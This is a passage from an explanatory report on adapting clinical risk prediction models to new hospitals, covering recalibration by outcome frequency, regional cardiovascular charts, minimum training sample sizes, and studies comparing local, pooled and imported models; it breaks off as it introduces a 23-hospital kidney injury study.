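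Adjusting a model's intercept and slope does not always correct even poor calibration. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, warns that simple updates are problematic when predictors have different effects where the model was developed and where it is used. Elayan and colleagues cite a study in which Yang and colleagues recalibrated a Western model of COPD risk for Chinese adults, and the model still overestimated their risk.

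*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* adds that a new intercept alone is typically not enough if the original model was trained on a small sample, because such a model is probably overfitted.

### Correcting for a different outcome frequency

A hospital can sometimes correct the intercept without any patient records at all, if it knows how common the outcome is. The formula follows from Bayes's theorem, which splits the odds of the outcome for a patient with characteristics x into two factors:

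p(y = 1 | x) / p(y = 0 | x) = [p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0)] × [p(y = 1) / p(y = 0)]

The first factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical these characteristics are of patients with the outcome than of patients without it. The second is the odds of the outcome in the population as a whole. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

logit p = log likelihood ratio + logit(frequency)

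If the likelihood ratios are the same in both places, only the last term differs. The hospital can subtract the old frequency and add its own:

logit p_local = logit p_model − logit(training frequency) + logit(local frequency)

Suppose that 17% of the training patients had the outcome, compared with 8% at the new hospital, and that the model predicts a 20% risk for a patient. The logits are −1.386 for the prediction, −1.586 for the training frequency and −2.442 for the local frequency. So logit p_local = −1.386 + 1.586 − 2.442 = −2.242, and the corrected risk is about 9.6%.

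This method also gives the model a new intercept, but the hospital calculates a from two frequencies instead of estimating it from patients' predictions and outcomes. The correction therefore takes little work, but it is also easier to get wrong.

### When the correction makes predictions worse

The formula assumes that patients with the outcome look the same in both places, as do patients without it, and that only the proportions of the two groups differ. This assumption, called prior-probability shift, often fails when the places differ in case mix.

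The invented model predicts a 60% risk for patients with a certain sign and 10% for everyone else. At the hospital where fewer patients have the sign, both risks are still exactly right, so the model needs no correction, even though 12.5% of patients have the outcome instead of 20%. If the hospital compared 12.5% with 20% and applied the formula, it would cut the predicted risks to about 46% and 6%. The model would then predict about 80 outcomes per 1,000 patients when there are 125.

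Estimating *a* from individual patients would have avoided this, because the average prediction would already have matched the outcomes, so *a* would have been 0.

The formula does even worse in a real example from Van Calster and colleagues. Researchers trained a model of blocked coronary arteries on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, where 31% had the disease, and tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The model already overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, but the formula would have raised every patient's odds by about 75% because the disease was more common there. The researchers improved the model's calibration by re-estimating its coefficients.

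### Antibiotic resistance at four medical centres

*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of the frequency correction. Laboratories need one to three days to identify which antibiotics will work against an infection, and doctors usually have to choose a drug before then. ARMD-Predict estimates the chance that the bacteria are resistant to each drug. It uses 7.5 million results, each for one antibiotic tested against one culture, from medical centres in California, North Carolina, Texas and Massachusetts.

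The formula is well suited to resistance rates because most hospitals already publish them in a table called an antibiogram. Users of the public research version can enter their local rate, and the software corrects each prediction.

To test this, the researchers trained models on three centres and applied them to the fourth, leaving out each centre in turn. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across bands of predicted risk.

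| Test | Error before correction | Error after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 combinations of model and centre | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| The five where resistance differed from training by at least 3 percentage points | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| Simulated centre with 40% resistance | 0.20 | 0.06 |

As expected, the correction helped most where resistance rates differed most. In the other 15 combinations, the averages imply a fall only from about 0.038 to 0.032, and four did not improve. The simulated result is impressive, but it is little evidence of how the correction would perform in real hospitals, because the simulation changed the mix of resistant and susceptible results while keeping the scores within each group the same, which guarantees that the formula's assumption holds.

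The test also favored recalibration because Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used the actual resistance rate among the results they were predicting. A hospital would have to estimate that rate from an earlier antibiogram, and resistance changes over time. They acknowledge this and recommend that a hospital set its estimate in advance and then keep monitoring calibration.

They also trained models on all four centres with and without a variable identifying the centre, and the median AUROC differed by less than 0.001. The models were built from decision trees, so they could have used the variable to give a predictor more weight in Texas than in Massachusetts, but apparently there was almost nothing to gain by doing so. Using the variable only to raise or lower all of a centre's predictions couldn't have changed the AUROC within that centre.

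This suggests that the same risk factors, above all earlier resistant infections, work in much the same way at all four centres, which supports using a shared model. However, all four are American academic centres, and the other predictors may already have indicated where a patient was treated, since the median neighbourhood deprivation score was 3 out of 100 at Stanford and 80 in North Carolina.

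Shared models sometimes performed worse at a new site, though. A model trained only at Stanford to predict whether vancomycin would work against urinary infections had an AUROC of 0.838 there and 0.738 in North Carolina. Recalibrating it with an antibiogram, a summary of local resistance rates, could not reverse that drop.

### One model for the world and one for Europe

Doctors have used recalibrated models on a far larger scale to help prevent heart attacks and strokes. *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts* (Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues, 2019) presents models that use one set of predictor effects for the whole world and adjust the level of risk in each of 21 regions. The models are separate for men and women, and their predictors are age, smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol.

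The adjustment can greatly change a patient's predicted risk. For a 60-year-old man who smokes and doesn't have diabetes, with a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg and a cholesterol of 5 mmol/L, the charts give a ten-year risk of 11% in Andean Latin America and 30% in central Asia.

Kaptoge and colleagues estimated the predictor effects from 376,177 people in 85 studies, two-thirds of them in Europe and most of the rest in North America. To recalibrate the model for each region, they needed only summary figures on how often heart attacks and strokes occur at each age and on the average levels of the risk factors. Including these averages avoids the error in the example of the invented sign. If a region has more heart attacks because more people smoke, the model already accounts for part of the difference and needs a smaller correction.

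There is good evidence that the predictors work similarly across regions. Separate models trained on a group of studies from Asia and the Pacific had broadly similar predictor effects to the worldwide models and ranked people almost exactly as well. In 19 outside studies, the C index, a version of the AUROC for outcomes that unfold over time, ranged from 0.69 to 0.83.

The evidence on calibration is much thinner. The researchers mainly compared predicted risks with the same regional estimates they had used for recalibration, so close agreement was to be expected. Only one outside study, from New Zealand, represented a whole country, and the predictions agreed well with what happened there. The regional estimates for many poorer countries rest on little or no local data, and a recalibrated model can't be more accurate than the estimates it is calibrated to.

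SCORE2, the corresponding model for Europe, uses the same approach with four risk regions. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* describes how its developers trained it on 677,684 people in 13 countries and assigned each European country to a region by its death rate from cardiovascular disease. In one of their examples, a 50-year-old man who smokes has a ten-year risk of 5.9% in a low-risk country and 14.0% in a very high-risk one, even though his blood pressure and cholesterol are the same. According to *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, the recalibration uses multipliers to convert death rates into rates of all heart attacks and strokes, including nonfatal ones.

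Maung, Trichia and colleagues (2026) tested SCORE2 on 95,660 people in Mexico City and 1,216 in Porto in *Validation of the European SCORE2 algorithm*. They conclude that the model was well calibrated in Mexico, though it slightly overestimated high risks, and less well calibrated in Portugal, where they recommend recalibrating it. The results are weak evidence for something as odd as a European model fitting Mexico better than Portugal, because only 60 people in the Portuguese study had a heart attack, a stroke or another of the events counted.

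The Mexican results also look weaker than the conclusion suggests. Everyone in the "high" category had a predicted risk of at least 2.5%, but only 1.9% had an event. In the "very high" category, predicted risks were at least 7.5%, but 6.6% had an event. Average follow-up was 9.7 years, so short follow-up explains little of the gap. SCORE2 seems to have overestimated risk for more than half of the Mexican participants.

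The choice of model can still matter after recalibration. *Regional variations in cardiovascular risk predictions* applied three models to 86,430 people from 53 national surveys. The average predicted ten-year risk was 3.7% with SCORE2, 7.8% with the WHO model and 12.4% with Framingham. The models don't all count the same events, and we can't tell which was closest because the surveys didn't record who later fell ill. But a health ministry that treats everyone above a fixed risk threshold would treat very different numbers of people depending on which model it used.

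### Find the cause first

All of these methods correct a model without identifying why it was wrong. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) think it is a mistake for researchers to adjust a miscalibrated model mathematically without considering the cause, a practice they call reflexive recalibration. Nigam Shah, a co-author, had earlier recommended fine-tuning models on local data.

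Their main argument is a thought experiment. Hospital A builds a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The cause, which nobody has looked for, is that pathologists at the two hospitals grade tumours differently. What should happen next depends on facts that the calibration figures don't contain:

- If most hospitals grade as A does, they should use the original model.
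- If most grade as B does, they should use the recalibrated one.
- If both methods are common, each hospital should choose the version that matches its pathologists.
- If there is a third common method, someone needs to make a third version.
- If B is about to adopt A's method, even B should go back to the original model.

This is a convincing case against publishing a recalibrated model as a general improvement, but it is less convincing as advice to hospital B, which wants correct predictions for its own patients. In the first four situations, the recalibrated model is the right one for B, whatever other hospitals do. It would harm B's patients only in the fifth, because B's practice is about to change, and a local model would have the same problem.

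Looking for the cause still has practical advantages. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model in which family history had a weaker effect than it did in hospital records. The developers had used data from a research study that recorded every affected relative, however distant or old. Doctors in ordinary practice tended to note only striking cases, such as a father who had an aggressive cancer when young. Anyone who knows this can predict where the model will go wrong without collecting new data at each hospital. Adjusting only the intercept would have left the family history coefficient unchanged and hidden the reason for the error.

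The lower death rate in Stockholm explains only roughly half of the hip fracture model's overestimation, although Mosfeldt and colleagues attribute the overestimation to it. The death rate was 27% in Stockholm, compared with 32% among the Danish patients. Applying the frequency formula to a predicted risk of 38% lowers it only to about 33%.

Doctors had put about 75% of the Swedish patients in the two most severe grades of illness before surgery, compared with a little over 40% of the Danish patients. The Swedish registers also lacked the model's mobility score, so the researchers constructed a substitute from two other scales. The Swedish patients may have been sicker and received better care, or Swedish doctors may grade more severely. Recalibration makes the same correction either way, but the predictions will become inaccurate again if the doctors' grading habits change.

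Swaminathan and colleagues accept that finding a cause takes expertise and good data, which a hospital may not have. They object only to recalibrating without investigating. If the predictions of a model already in use are causing harm, it might be sensible for the hospital to correct them first and treat the correction as temporary until someone has explained why it was needed.

### How local is "local"?

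Advice to recalibrate a model to local conditions does not define what counts as local. The WHO charts divide the world into 21 regions and SCORE2 divides Europe into four, while ARMD-Predict accepts a separate figure for each hospital. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that there is no agreed answer and that political borders are a poor guide. They expect patients in London to differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. A separate study in every hospital would be impractical in the United States, where about 5,000 hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds.

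The English COPD data happen to include both London and the North East. The shared models predicted the following death rates for patients diagnosed between late 2012 and 2014, after the training period:

| Patients | Number | Predicted deaths within five years | Actual deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All regions | 10,907 | 24% | 21% |
| London | 1,492 | 25% | 19% |
| North East | 235 | 25% | 25% |

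About half of London's error also appears in the national figures, probably because survival improved everywhere after the training period. A single national update would have removed that half, so a correction specific to London would only need to address the rest.

The model seems to need no correction in the North East, where a national update would apparently have made its predictions too low. But we can't be sure, because the region had only 235 patients and the 95% confidence interval for its calibration error includes both zero and the error found nationally.

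A correction for a smaller area can fit its patients more closely, but it is estimated from fewer outcomes. In the North East, a national correction may not suit the patients, while a regional one would be based on about 59 deaths. Partial pooling combines the two by weighting a site's own data against everyone else's.

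## How many patients does a hospital need to train its own model?

A hospital may treat too few patients to train a local model well, even though such a model might suit them best. The COPD model trained on 235 patients in North East England had this problem. This is the second main objection to local training, after the argument that hospitals can recalibrate a shared model. To help judge it, one calculation gives the number of patients needed to keep a model from learning too many chance patterns, and another gives the number at which local data become more useful than a large pool.

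### How chance patterns get into a model

Suppose that a drug has no effect on an outcome that occurs in 5% of patients, and that 40 patients in a hospital's training data took it. On average, two of the 40 will have the outcome. But in about a quarter of such hospitals, either none or at least four of them will, by chance. A model trained on that data will wrongly associate the drug with a lower risk or with at least double the risk. Each additional predictor is another chance for this kind of error.

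A model that has learned many chance patterns is overfitted. Its predictions for new patients are too extreme, even at the same hospital, so its calibration slope is below 1. Developers can partly correct this by shrinkage, which means multiplying every coefficient by a factor S below 1 and then resetting the intercept. In *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019) describe a model that predicted death within a year, developed from 394 patients with diabetes who were starting dialysis, 84 of whom died. Its developers estimated S at 0.903. Shrinkage lowered the coefficient for smoking from 0.631 to 0.570, which reduced the estimated increase in the odds of death from 88% to 77%.

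Shrinkage can't fix a model trained on very few patients, because the developers have to estimate the shrinkage factor S from the same data. Riley, Ensor and colleagues point out in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (2020) that when a model looks excellent by luck, the estimated correction is typically too weak. The same problem affects penalised methods such as the lasso, which shrink coefficients during training.

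### A minimum sample size

The 2019 paper therefore asks how many patients a developer needs for the expected shrinkage to be small in the first place. The answer is

n = P / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

where ln is the natural logarithm and

- n is the number of patients in the training data.
- P is the number of predictor parameters, meaning all the coefficients that the developers consider, including any they later drop. A tumour grade with three levels counts as two.
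- S is the expected shrinkage factor, usually set at 0.9.
- R² is the Cox-Snell R², a measure of how much of the variation in the outcome the model will explain in new patients. Its maximum is below 1 and depends on how common the outcome is.

The formula starts from the likelihood ratio statistic, LR, which measures how much better the model fits the training data than a model that gives everyone the same risk. P useless predictors raise LR by about P on average, so the share of the fit that is probably due to chance is P/LR, and the shrinkage factor is S = 1 − P/LR. For S to be 0.9, LR must be ten times P. LR also equals −n ln(1 − R²), where R² is measured in the training data. That R² is too high for new patients, so Riley and colleagues replace it with R²/S, where R² is now the value expected in new patients. Solving for n gives the formula.

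As an example, take a model with 20 parameters and an outcome that 5% of patients have. The maximum R² is then about 0.328. Developers who don't know how well their model will perform can assume 15% of the maximum, which is 0.049 and corresponds to an AUROC of very roughly 0.77. The logarithm of 1 − 0.049/0.9 is −0.0562, and multiplying by S − 1 gives 0.00562. So n is 20/0.00562, or about 3,600 patients, of whom 180 would have the outcome. (Riley and colleagues round R² to 0.05 in a similar example about pre-eclampsia and get 3,500 women.)

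The table repeats the calculation for other outcome frequencies, again with 20 parameters and 15% of the maximum R².

| Patients with the outcome | Patients needed | Number with the outcome | Per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 11,200 | 112 | 6 |
| 5% | 3,600 | 178 | 9 |
| 10% | 2,400 | 241 | 12 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 359 | 18 |

For decades, researchers have relied on a rule of thumb of ten patients with the outcome for each model parameter. The table shows why no single ratio can suit every model. The number of patients needed also rises steeply when the predictors are weak. *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes a lung cancer model with 49 parameters, an expected AUROC of only 0.68 and an outcome frequency of 5%. Developing it would require data from 21,586 people, including 1,080 with cancer.

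Two further criteria limit the optimism in the model's apparent fit and the error in the average risk, but they are usually less demanding.

### How long a hospital would have to wait

Large hospitals can easily collect 3,600 patients if the model covers most of their admissions. The 2021 study of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan included about 14 times as many cases as the example requires.

Small units need much longer to collect enough patients. An intensive care unit with five beds, 70% of them occupied on average, treats about 320 patients a year if each stays four days. It would need 11 years to reach 3,600 patients, while a hospital with 100 such beds would need about seven months. But a large hospital faces the same problem when it wants a model for a narrow group of patients. If its surgeons perform an operation 300 times a year, it will need 12 years of data on that operation.

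By then, the oldest records will describe care that the hospital no longer gives. For example, a model trained on the whole decade of British and Irish heart operations would have overestimated the risk at the end of the decade, because the death rate was falling. A hospital's patients from ten years ago may resemble its current patients less than the current patients of a hospital across town do. The case for local training depends on local data being more relevant, and this becomes less true the further back a hospital has to go.

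A small hospital can also use a model with fewer parameters, since the required sample size is proportional to the number of parameters. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021), in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, predicted heart failure in 871,687 people from 225 English general practices. In practices left out of the training, a model with only four coefficients, for age, sex, smoking and ethnicity, had an average AUROC-type statistic of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for a model with 66 coefficients. By the formula, a model with four parameters would need only about 700 patients in the 5% example.

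### What the minimum doesn't guarantee

The formula gives the minimum number of patients needed for a calibration slope of about 0.9 on average. If many hospitals each trained a model on that many patients, some would get a much worse slope. Each hospital trains its model on only one sample, so it has reason to care about how much the slope varies between samples. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) criticises current methods for ignoring this variation.

 

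Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, instead look for the sample size that gives a good enough model 80% of the time. For a slope of 0.9, their software estimates that 3,510, 4,198 and 1,439 patients are needed in three examples. Another program with the same target gives 940, 5,047 and 1,857. The estimates for the first example differ almost fourfold, so a hospital should treat any such estimate as a rough guide.

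Even a model with a good average slope can give an individual patient an unreliable prediction. In the example with 3,600 patients, a standard approximation suggests that someone with a true risk of 10% could easily receive a prediction anywhere from 5% to 18%, depending on which patients happened to be in the training data. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) expresses this uncertainty as the number of identical patients whose average outcome would estimate the risk with the same uncertainty. For this patient, the number is only about 85. Thomassen and colleagues also found that models with similar overall performance could give the same patients substantially different risks.

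### Flexible methods usually need more

Random forests, neural networks and similar methods can fit curves and combinations of predictors that a simple regression leaves out, so they have more ways to learn chance patterns. Riley and colleagues cite evidence that these methods may need more than ten times as many patients with the outcome per predictor as logistic regression. In the three examples from Shamsutdinova and colleagues, these methods needed five to ten times as many patients on average. At that rate, the five-bed unit would need to collect data for more than 50 years.

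Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, reach the opposite conclusion, that models built from many decision trees can need far fewer patients than the regression formula requires. They trained such models on samples of different sizes from 13 large health datasets. On Canadian covid-19 records, 670 patients were enough for one method, while the formula required 19,168. On a Canadian health survey, the figures were 100 and 3,667.

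The disagreement comes mostly from the performance target. Mitsakakis and colleagues consider a sample large enough if the model is likely to reach 85% of the AUROC it would have with the full dataset. If the full dataset gives an AUROC of 0.80, they accept 0.68, which loses 40% of the model's advantage over random guessing (an AUROC of 0.50). Cardiovascular models typically lose only 11% of that advantage when researchers test them on outside patients. A hospital that settled for the 85% target could therefore do much worse with its own model than with an imported one. Mitsakakis and colleagues also didn't test calibration, which the regression formula is mainly designed to protect.

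In one of their comparisons, the formula gives an absurd-looking minimum of 662,957 patients, when 1,410 were enough. That minimum is based on 11,000 parameters, most of them presumably categories of medical codes, and the researchers had compressed such codes before training. Their results are good evidence that tree-based models can learn a rough ranking from little data, and that nobody should apply the regression formula to them mechanically.

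### Most published models are too small

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, checked the sample sizes used to develop logistic regression models published in July 2020. They could calculate the minimum sample size for 94 studies, and 73% of those fell short. The median study needed 75 more patients with the outcome.

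Readers could hardly have told from the reported results which studies were too small. The median AUROC was 0.83 in those studies and 0.84 in the others. Only half of the 94 studies reported an AUROC corrected for overfitting.

Machine learning studies are no better at choosing an adequate sample size. Tsegaye and colleagues reviewed 36 cancer studies published in December 2022, and only one justified its sample size. Of the 17 that gave enough information to check, five met the minimum for regression, and flexible methods probably need more patients than regression does.

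### Testing a shared model first

Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, advise researchers with small datasets to consider validating an existing model before developing another. This is good advice for most small hospitals, but a precise validation also takes a lot of data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each on 100 patients. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30%. A hospital that tested a model on so few patients might reject it even if it was well calibrated.

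If the outcome is rare, testing a model on even the usual minimum of 100 to 200 patients with the outcome can require thousands of patients in total. *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* calculates that testing a model for an outcome that occurs in 1.8% of patients requires 9,835 patients, 177 of them with the outcome. Training the model in the 20-parameter example requires almost exactly the same number of patients with the outcome.

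If a hospital trains its own model on too few patients, all its later patients get worse predictions, whereas testing a shared model on too few leaves the hospital unsure how good the model is. The shared model's predictions are still based on everyone in the original training data.

The minimums for recalibration are much lower. For an outcome with a frequency of 10%, Riley and colleagues require just 139 patients to estimate the average risk to within five percentage points. This standard is very loose and barely separates a hospital where 5% of patients have the outcome from one where 15% do. Updating the slope as well adds one parameter, and with P = 1 the formula gives about 180 patients in the 5% example. Only nine of them would have the outcome, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from roughly 0.4 to 1.6. A hospital that wants a dependable correction should collect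 several times these minimums.

### When local data beat a large pool

A hospital with enough patients for a decent local model might still get a better one from pooled data. To see when, suppose that the true value of one coefficient varies between hospitals with variance t², and that a pooled model estimates the average value almost perfectly. A hospital that uses this average has an expected squared error of t², however many patients it has.

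If the hospital estimates the coefficient from its own n patients, the expected squared error is v/n, where v depends on the predictor and on how common the outcome is. Local estimation is better when v/n is smaller than t², which means when

n > v / t²

For a predictor rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, v is about 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the frequency of the outcome. If 10% of patients have the outcome, v is about 11, and the crossover is near 1,100 patients when t is 0.1 and 4,400 when t is 0.05. If 5% have the outcome, both crossovers nearly double.

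A t of 0.1 means fairly modest differences between hospitals. If a predictor multiplies the odds of the outcome by 1.5 at the average hospital, it multiplies them by between 1.2 and 1.8 at 95% of hospitals. With a t of 0.05, the range is about 1.4 to 1.65.

The next table applies this to a model with 20 such predictors and an outcome frequency of 10%. It shows the typical range of predictions, one standard error either side, for a patient whose true risk is 10%.

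| Model | Typical range of predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Local, 500 patients | 5–18% |
| Local, 1,100 patients | 7–15% |
| Local, 4,400 patients | 8–12% |
| Local, 20,000 patients | 9–11% |
| Pooled, t = 0.1 | 7–15% |
| Pooled, t = 0.05 | 8–12% |

The minimum sample size needed to limit overfitting depends on the number of predictors, but the crossover doesn't, because each predictor adds to both kinds of error. With 20 parameters and a t of 0.1, a hospital with 1,500 patients would be past the crossover, so its own model would outperform the pooled one. But that model would still be overfitted, because the hospital needs 2,400 patients to limit overfitting.

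The calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the pool's average, which in practice comes from a limited number of hospitals. Including it would move the crossover slightly in favour of local data. In the calculation, the predictors are uncorrelated and both models use the same ones, but a hospital training its own model could add useful measurements that others don't record. The calculation also has the hospital choose one estimate or the other, although partial pooling would let it combine them.

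The calculation also assumes that both models predict the average risk correctly. Hospitals often differ more in average risk than in the effects of predictors, and a local correction then needs far fewer patients to improve predictions. In the heart failure study by Takada and colleagues, the ratio of observed to predicted cases varied between practices with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on the log scale. Substituting 0.2 for t lowers the crossover for the intercept to about 280 patients at an outcome frequency of 10%. This helps explain why adjusting the intercept of a shared model can be worthwhile at hospitals far too small to train their own.

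The same study gives a rough idea of t. The calibration slope varied between practices with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the coefficients vary independently of one another, the spread of the patients' scores implies a t of roughly 0.12, and a crossover of about 800 patients for an outcome that occurs in 10% of patients. But these were general practices in one country, and the outcome was heart failure over several years. Hospitals predicting sepsis or readmission may differ more from one another. A hospital also can't estimate t from its own records, because that requires data from many hospitals.

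## Which predicts better, a local model, a pooled model or an imported one?

Researchers can compare local, pooled and imported models directly by training each with the same algorithm, for the same outcome, and testing them all on the same patients. Comparing Epic's two sepsis models doesn't isolate the effect of local tuning, because the models also differ in other ways.

In the studies that come closest to answering this question, pooled models usually predicted about as well as local ones, or better, at the hospitals whose data they were trained on. Models imported from a single hospital usually did worse, but how much worse varied greatly.

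### One infection at three hospitals

In an early comparison, Wiens, Guttag and Horvitz (*A study in transfer learning*, 2014) predicted at admission which patients would test positive for *Clostridium difficile* during their stay. They used 132,853 admissions to three hospitals in one American network, training penalised logistic regressions on one year's patients and testing them on the next year's. About 1% of patients tested positive, so the smallest hospital had only 82 cases to train on. The table shows the AUROC at each hospital.

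| Training data | Hospital A (82 cases) | Hospital B (161 cases) | Hospital C (426 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own patients only | 0.775 | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Other two hospitals only | 0.824 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| All three, shared predictors only | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.766 |
| All three, plus the hospital's own predictors | 0.824 | 0.822 | 0.811 |

The last row shows a version that Wiens and colleagues built for each hospital, which learned from all the patients but kept that hospital's own predictors. An ordinary pooled model has to leave out these predictors, such as ward names and doctors' identification numbers, because other hospitals lack them or because they mean nothing elsewhere. The hospital-specific version was either the best or within 0.003 of the best at each hospital. The local model was marginally ahead at hospital C, although Wiens and colleagues describe their approach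 as consistently the best.

Outside data helped the smallest hospital most, as one would expect, but sample size doesn't explain all the results. When Wiens and colleagues trained models on either 5,000 of a hospital's own admissions or 10,000 from the other two, the model trained on the hospital's own data predicted better at B and C but worse at A. Distance was also a poor guide to which outside data would help. Data from hospital C, in another city, seemed to suit A better than data from B, which is only ten miles from A.

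At hospital C, the ordinary pooled model did much worse than the local one (AUROC 0.766 compared with 0.814). Most of the gap probably arose because the pooled model lacked predictors specific to C. There were 177 of them, including 95 medicines that patients took at home. When Wiens and colleagues removed these predictors from the local model, its AUROC fell to 0.776. So a hospital's own model may do well because the hospital keeps better records, even if its patients are much like everyone else's.

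Hospital A matters most here, but it had only 94 cases in the test year, and the confidence interval for its local model runs from 0.74 to 0.82. Wiens and colleagues also measured only how well the models ranked patients, so we don't know which predicted risks were accurate.

### Calcium tests and children's heights

Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021) had far more data for each local model in *Prediction across healthcare settings*. They used 288,962 visits to three American emergency departments to predict, from the first hour of a visit, whether doctors would admit the patient. Two are at children's hospitals in Boston and Los Angeles, and the third is at South Shore Hospital, a general hospital in Massachusetts.

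Earlier work had shown that models predicting hospital admission pick up local habits. At one hospital, an order for a blood calcium test strongly predicted admission, whatever the result, because doctors there included the test in a routine set for the sickest patients. At another, patients whose height had been measured were more likely to be admitted, because staff measured height almost exclusively in patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder.

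All the models used gradient-boosted trees. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Model | Boston | Los Angeles | South Shore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pooled | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Imported from Boston | – | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Imported from Los Angeles | 0.62 | – | 0.65 |
| Imported from South Shore | 0.64 | 0.62 | – |
| Trained locally, with predictors chosen elsewhere | 0.87–0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

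For the models in the last row, which they call "calibrated", Barak-Corren and colleagues took a list of 20 predictors from one hospital and trained a new model on the next hospital's data. The result is essentially a local model with a borrowed list of predictors, not a recalibrated model in the usual sense. Its good results therefore don't show that a hospital can repair an imported model by recalibrating it. Recalibration would not have changed the AUROC of 0.62.

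The paper is also inconsistent about the pooled model. The abstract and methods describe a model trained on data from all three hospitals, but a note under the results table describes one trained in Boston and applied elsewhere "as is", which would be an imported model. The note is almost certainly wrong, because the Boston model scored only 0.85 and 0.74 at the other two hospitals.

The size of the datasets helps explain why the local and pooled models tied. Each hospital had at least 76,000 visits, so its local model had little need for outside data. The pooled model could also use information such as postcodes to distinguish the hospitals and adjust its predictions for each.

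The imported models did badly. When the threshold was set to flag 10% of the patients who went home, the Los Angeles model caught only 10% of admissions in Boston, as flagging patients at random would. Age can't be the reason, because both hospitals mainly treat children, and the Boston model did much better in Los Angeles than the Los Angeles model did in Boston.

I expect a model designed for export to do better than this. Barak-Corren and colleagues let the algorithm choose from thousands of predictors, and some of the important ones were specific to one hospital, such as postcodes and which staff members were involved. A developer who wanted other hospitals to use the model would have left these out. The model also predicted a doctor's decision, which depends on how the hospital operates.

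### Inside and outside the pool

A pooled model has an advantage at any hospital that supplied its training data, because it has already learned from that hospital's patients and practices. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, tested a pooled version of Pacmed Critical both at such hospitals and at one outside the pool. This commercial model helps Dutch doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care by estimating the risk that the patient will return or die within seven days.

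Dam and colleagues studied 44,837 patients at three hospitals. They trained a local model at each hospital and a pooled model on data from two of them, Maasstad in Rotterdam and OLVG in Amsterdam. The pooled data did not include patients from the third, Amsterdam UMC, which is an academic hospital.

| Model | AUROC at Maasstad | AUROC at OLVG | AUROC at Amsterdam UMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.689 | 0.697 |
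| OLVG | 0.705 | 0.740 | 0.705 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.765 |
| Pooled (Maasstad and OLVG) | 0.709 | 0.740 | 0.711 |

The pooled model performed as well as the local models at the two hospitals that contributed data. At Amsterdam UMC, the pooled model scored 0.054 lower than the hospital's own model, the OLVG model 0.060 lower and the Maasstad model 0.068 lower. The differences between these three outside models are too small to show that pooling data from two hospitals helps a third.

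Most of the pooled model's shortfall at Amsterdam UMC came from overestimating the risk of heart surgery patients relative to the others. They made up nearly half of the patients there, and the model predicted that 6.8% of them would return or die, but only 2.2% did. For everyone else it predicted 9.3%, almost exactly the actual 9.2%. Within each group, it ranked patients nearly as well as the local model did (0.759 compared with 0.773 after heart surgery, and 0.666 compared with 0.681 for the rest).

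Recalibrating the model for the whole hospital wouldn't correct this. If every patient's odds were lowered until the average was right, the prediction for heart surgery patients would be roughly 4.9%, still more than twice the actual figure. The prediction for the others would be roughly 6.8%, which is too low. A separate correction for heart surgery patients would need only one more number and would probably restore much of the model's lost ability to rank patients by risk. Dam and colleagues suggest that the hospitals differ in surgical technique and in their strict local protocols for discharge after heart surgery.

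*Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* gives a result much more favourable to imported models. Researchers used data from half of 46 American hospitals to train a model that predicts death in hospital, then tested it at the other half. At the largest test hospital, the imported model had an AUROC of 0.849 after recalibration, while a local model had 0.614 at first and 0.796 after training on 2,400 patients.

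The two results need not conflict, because the Dutch local model had about five times as many training patients as the American one and was compared with a model from two hospitals rather than about 23. The American local model also had 82 predictors, for which the minimum sample size formula gives nearly 10,000 patients if 10% of patients died, under the assumptions used earlier. Although the imported model did well at the largest hospital, its AUROC at the others ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43.

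### Heart surgery at 23 hospitals

The strongest evidence for pooling comes from *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026), which tested the assumption that local training produces better models by predicting acute kidney injury after heart surgery. The training data covered 43,926 operations at 23 American hospitals, and the researchers tested the models on later patients.

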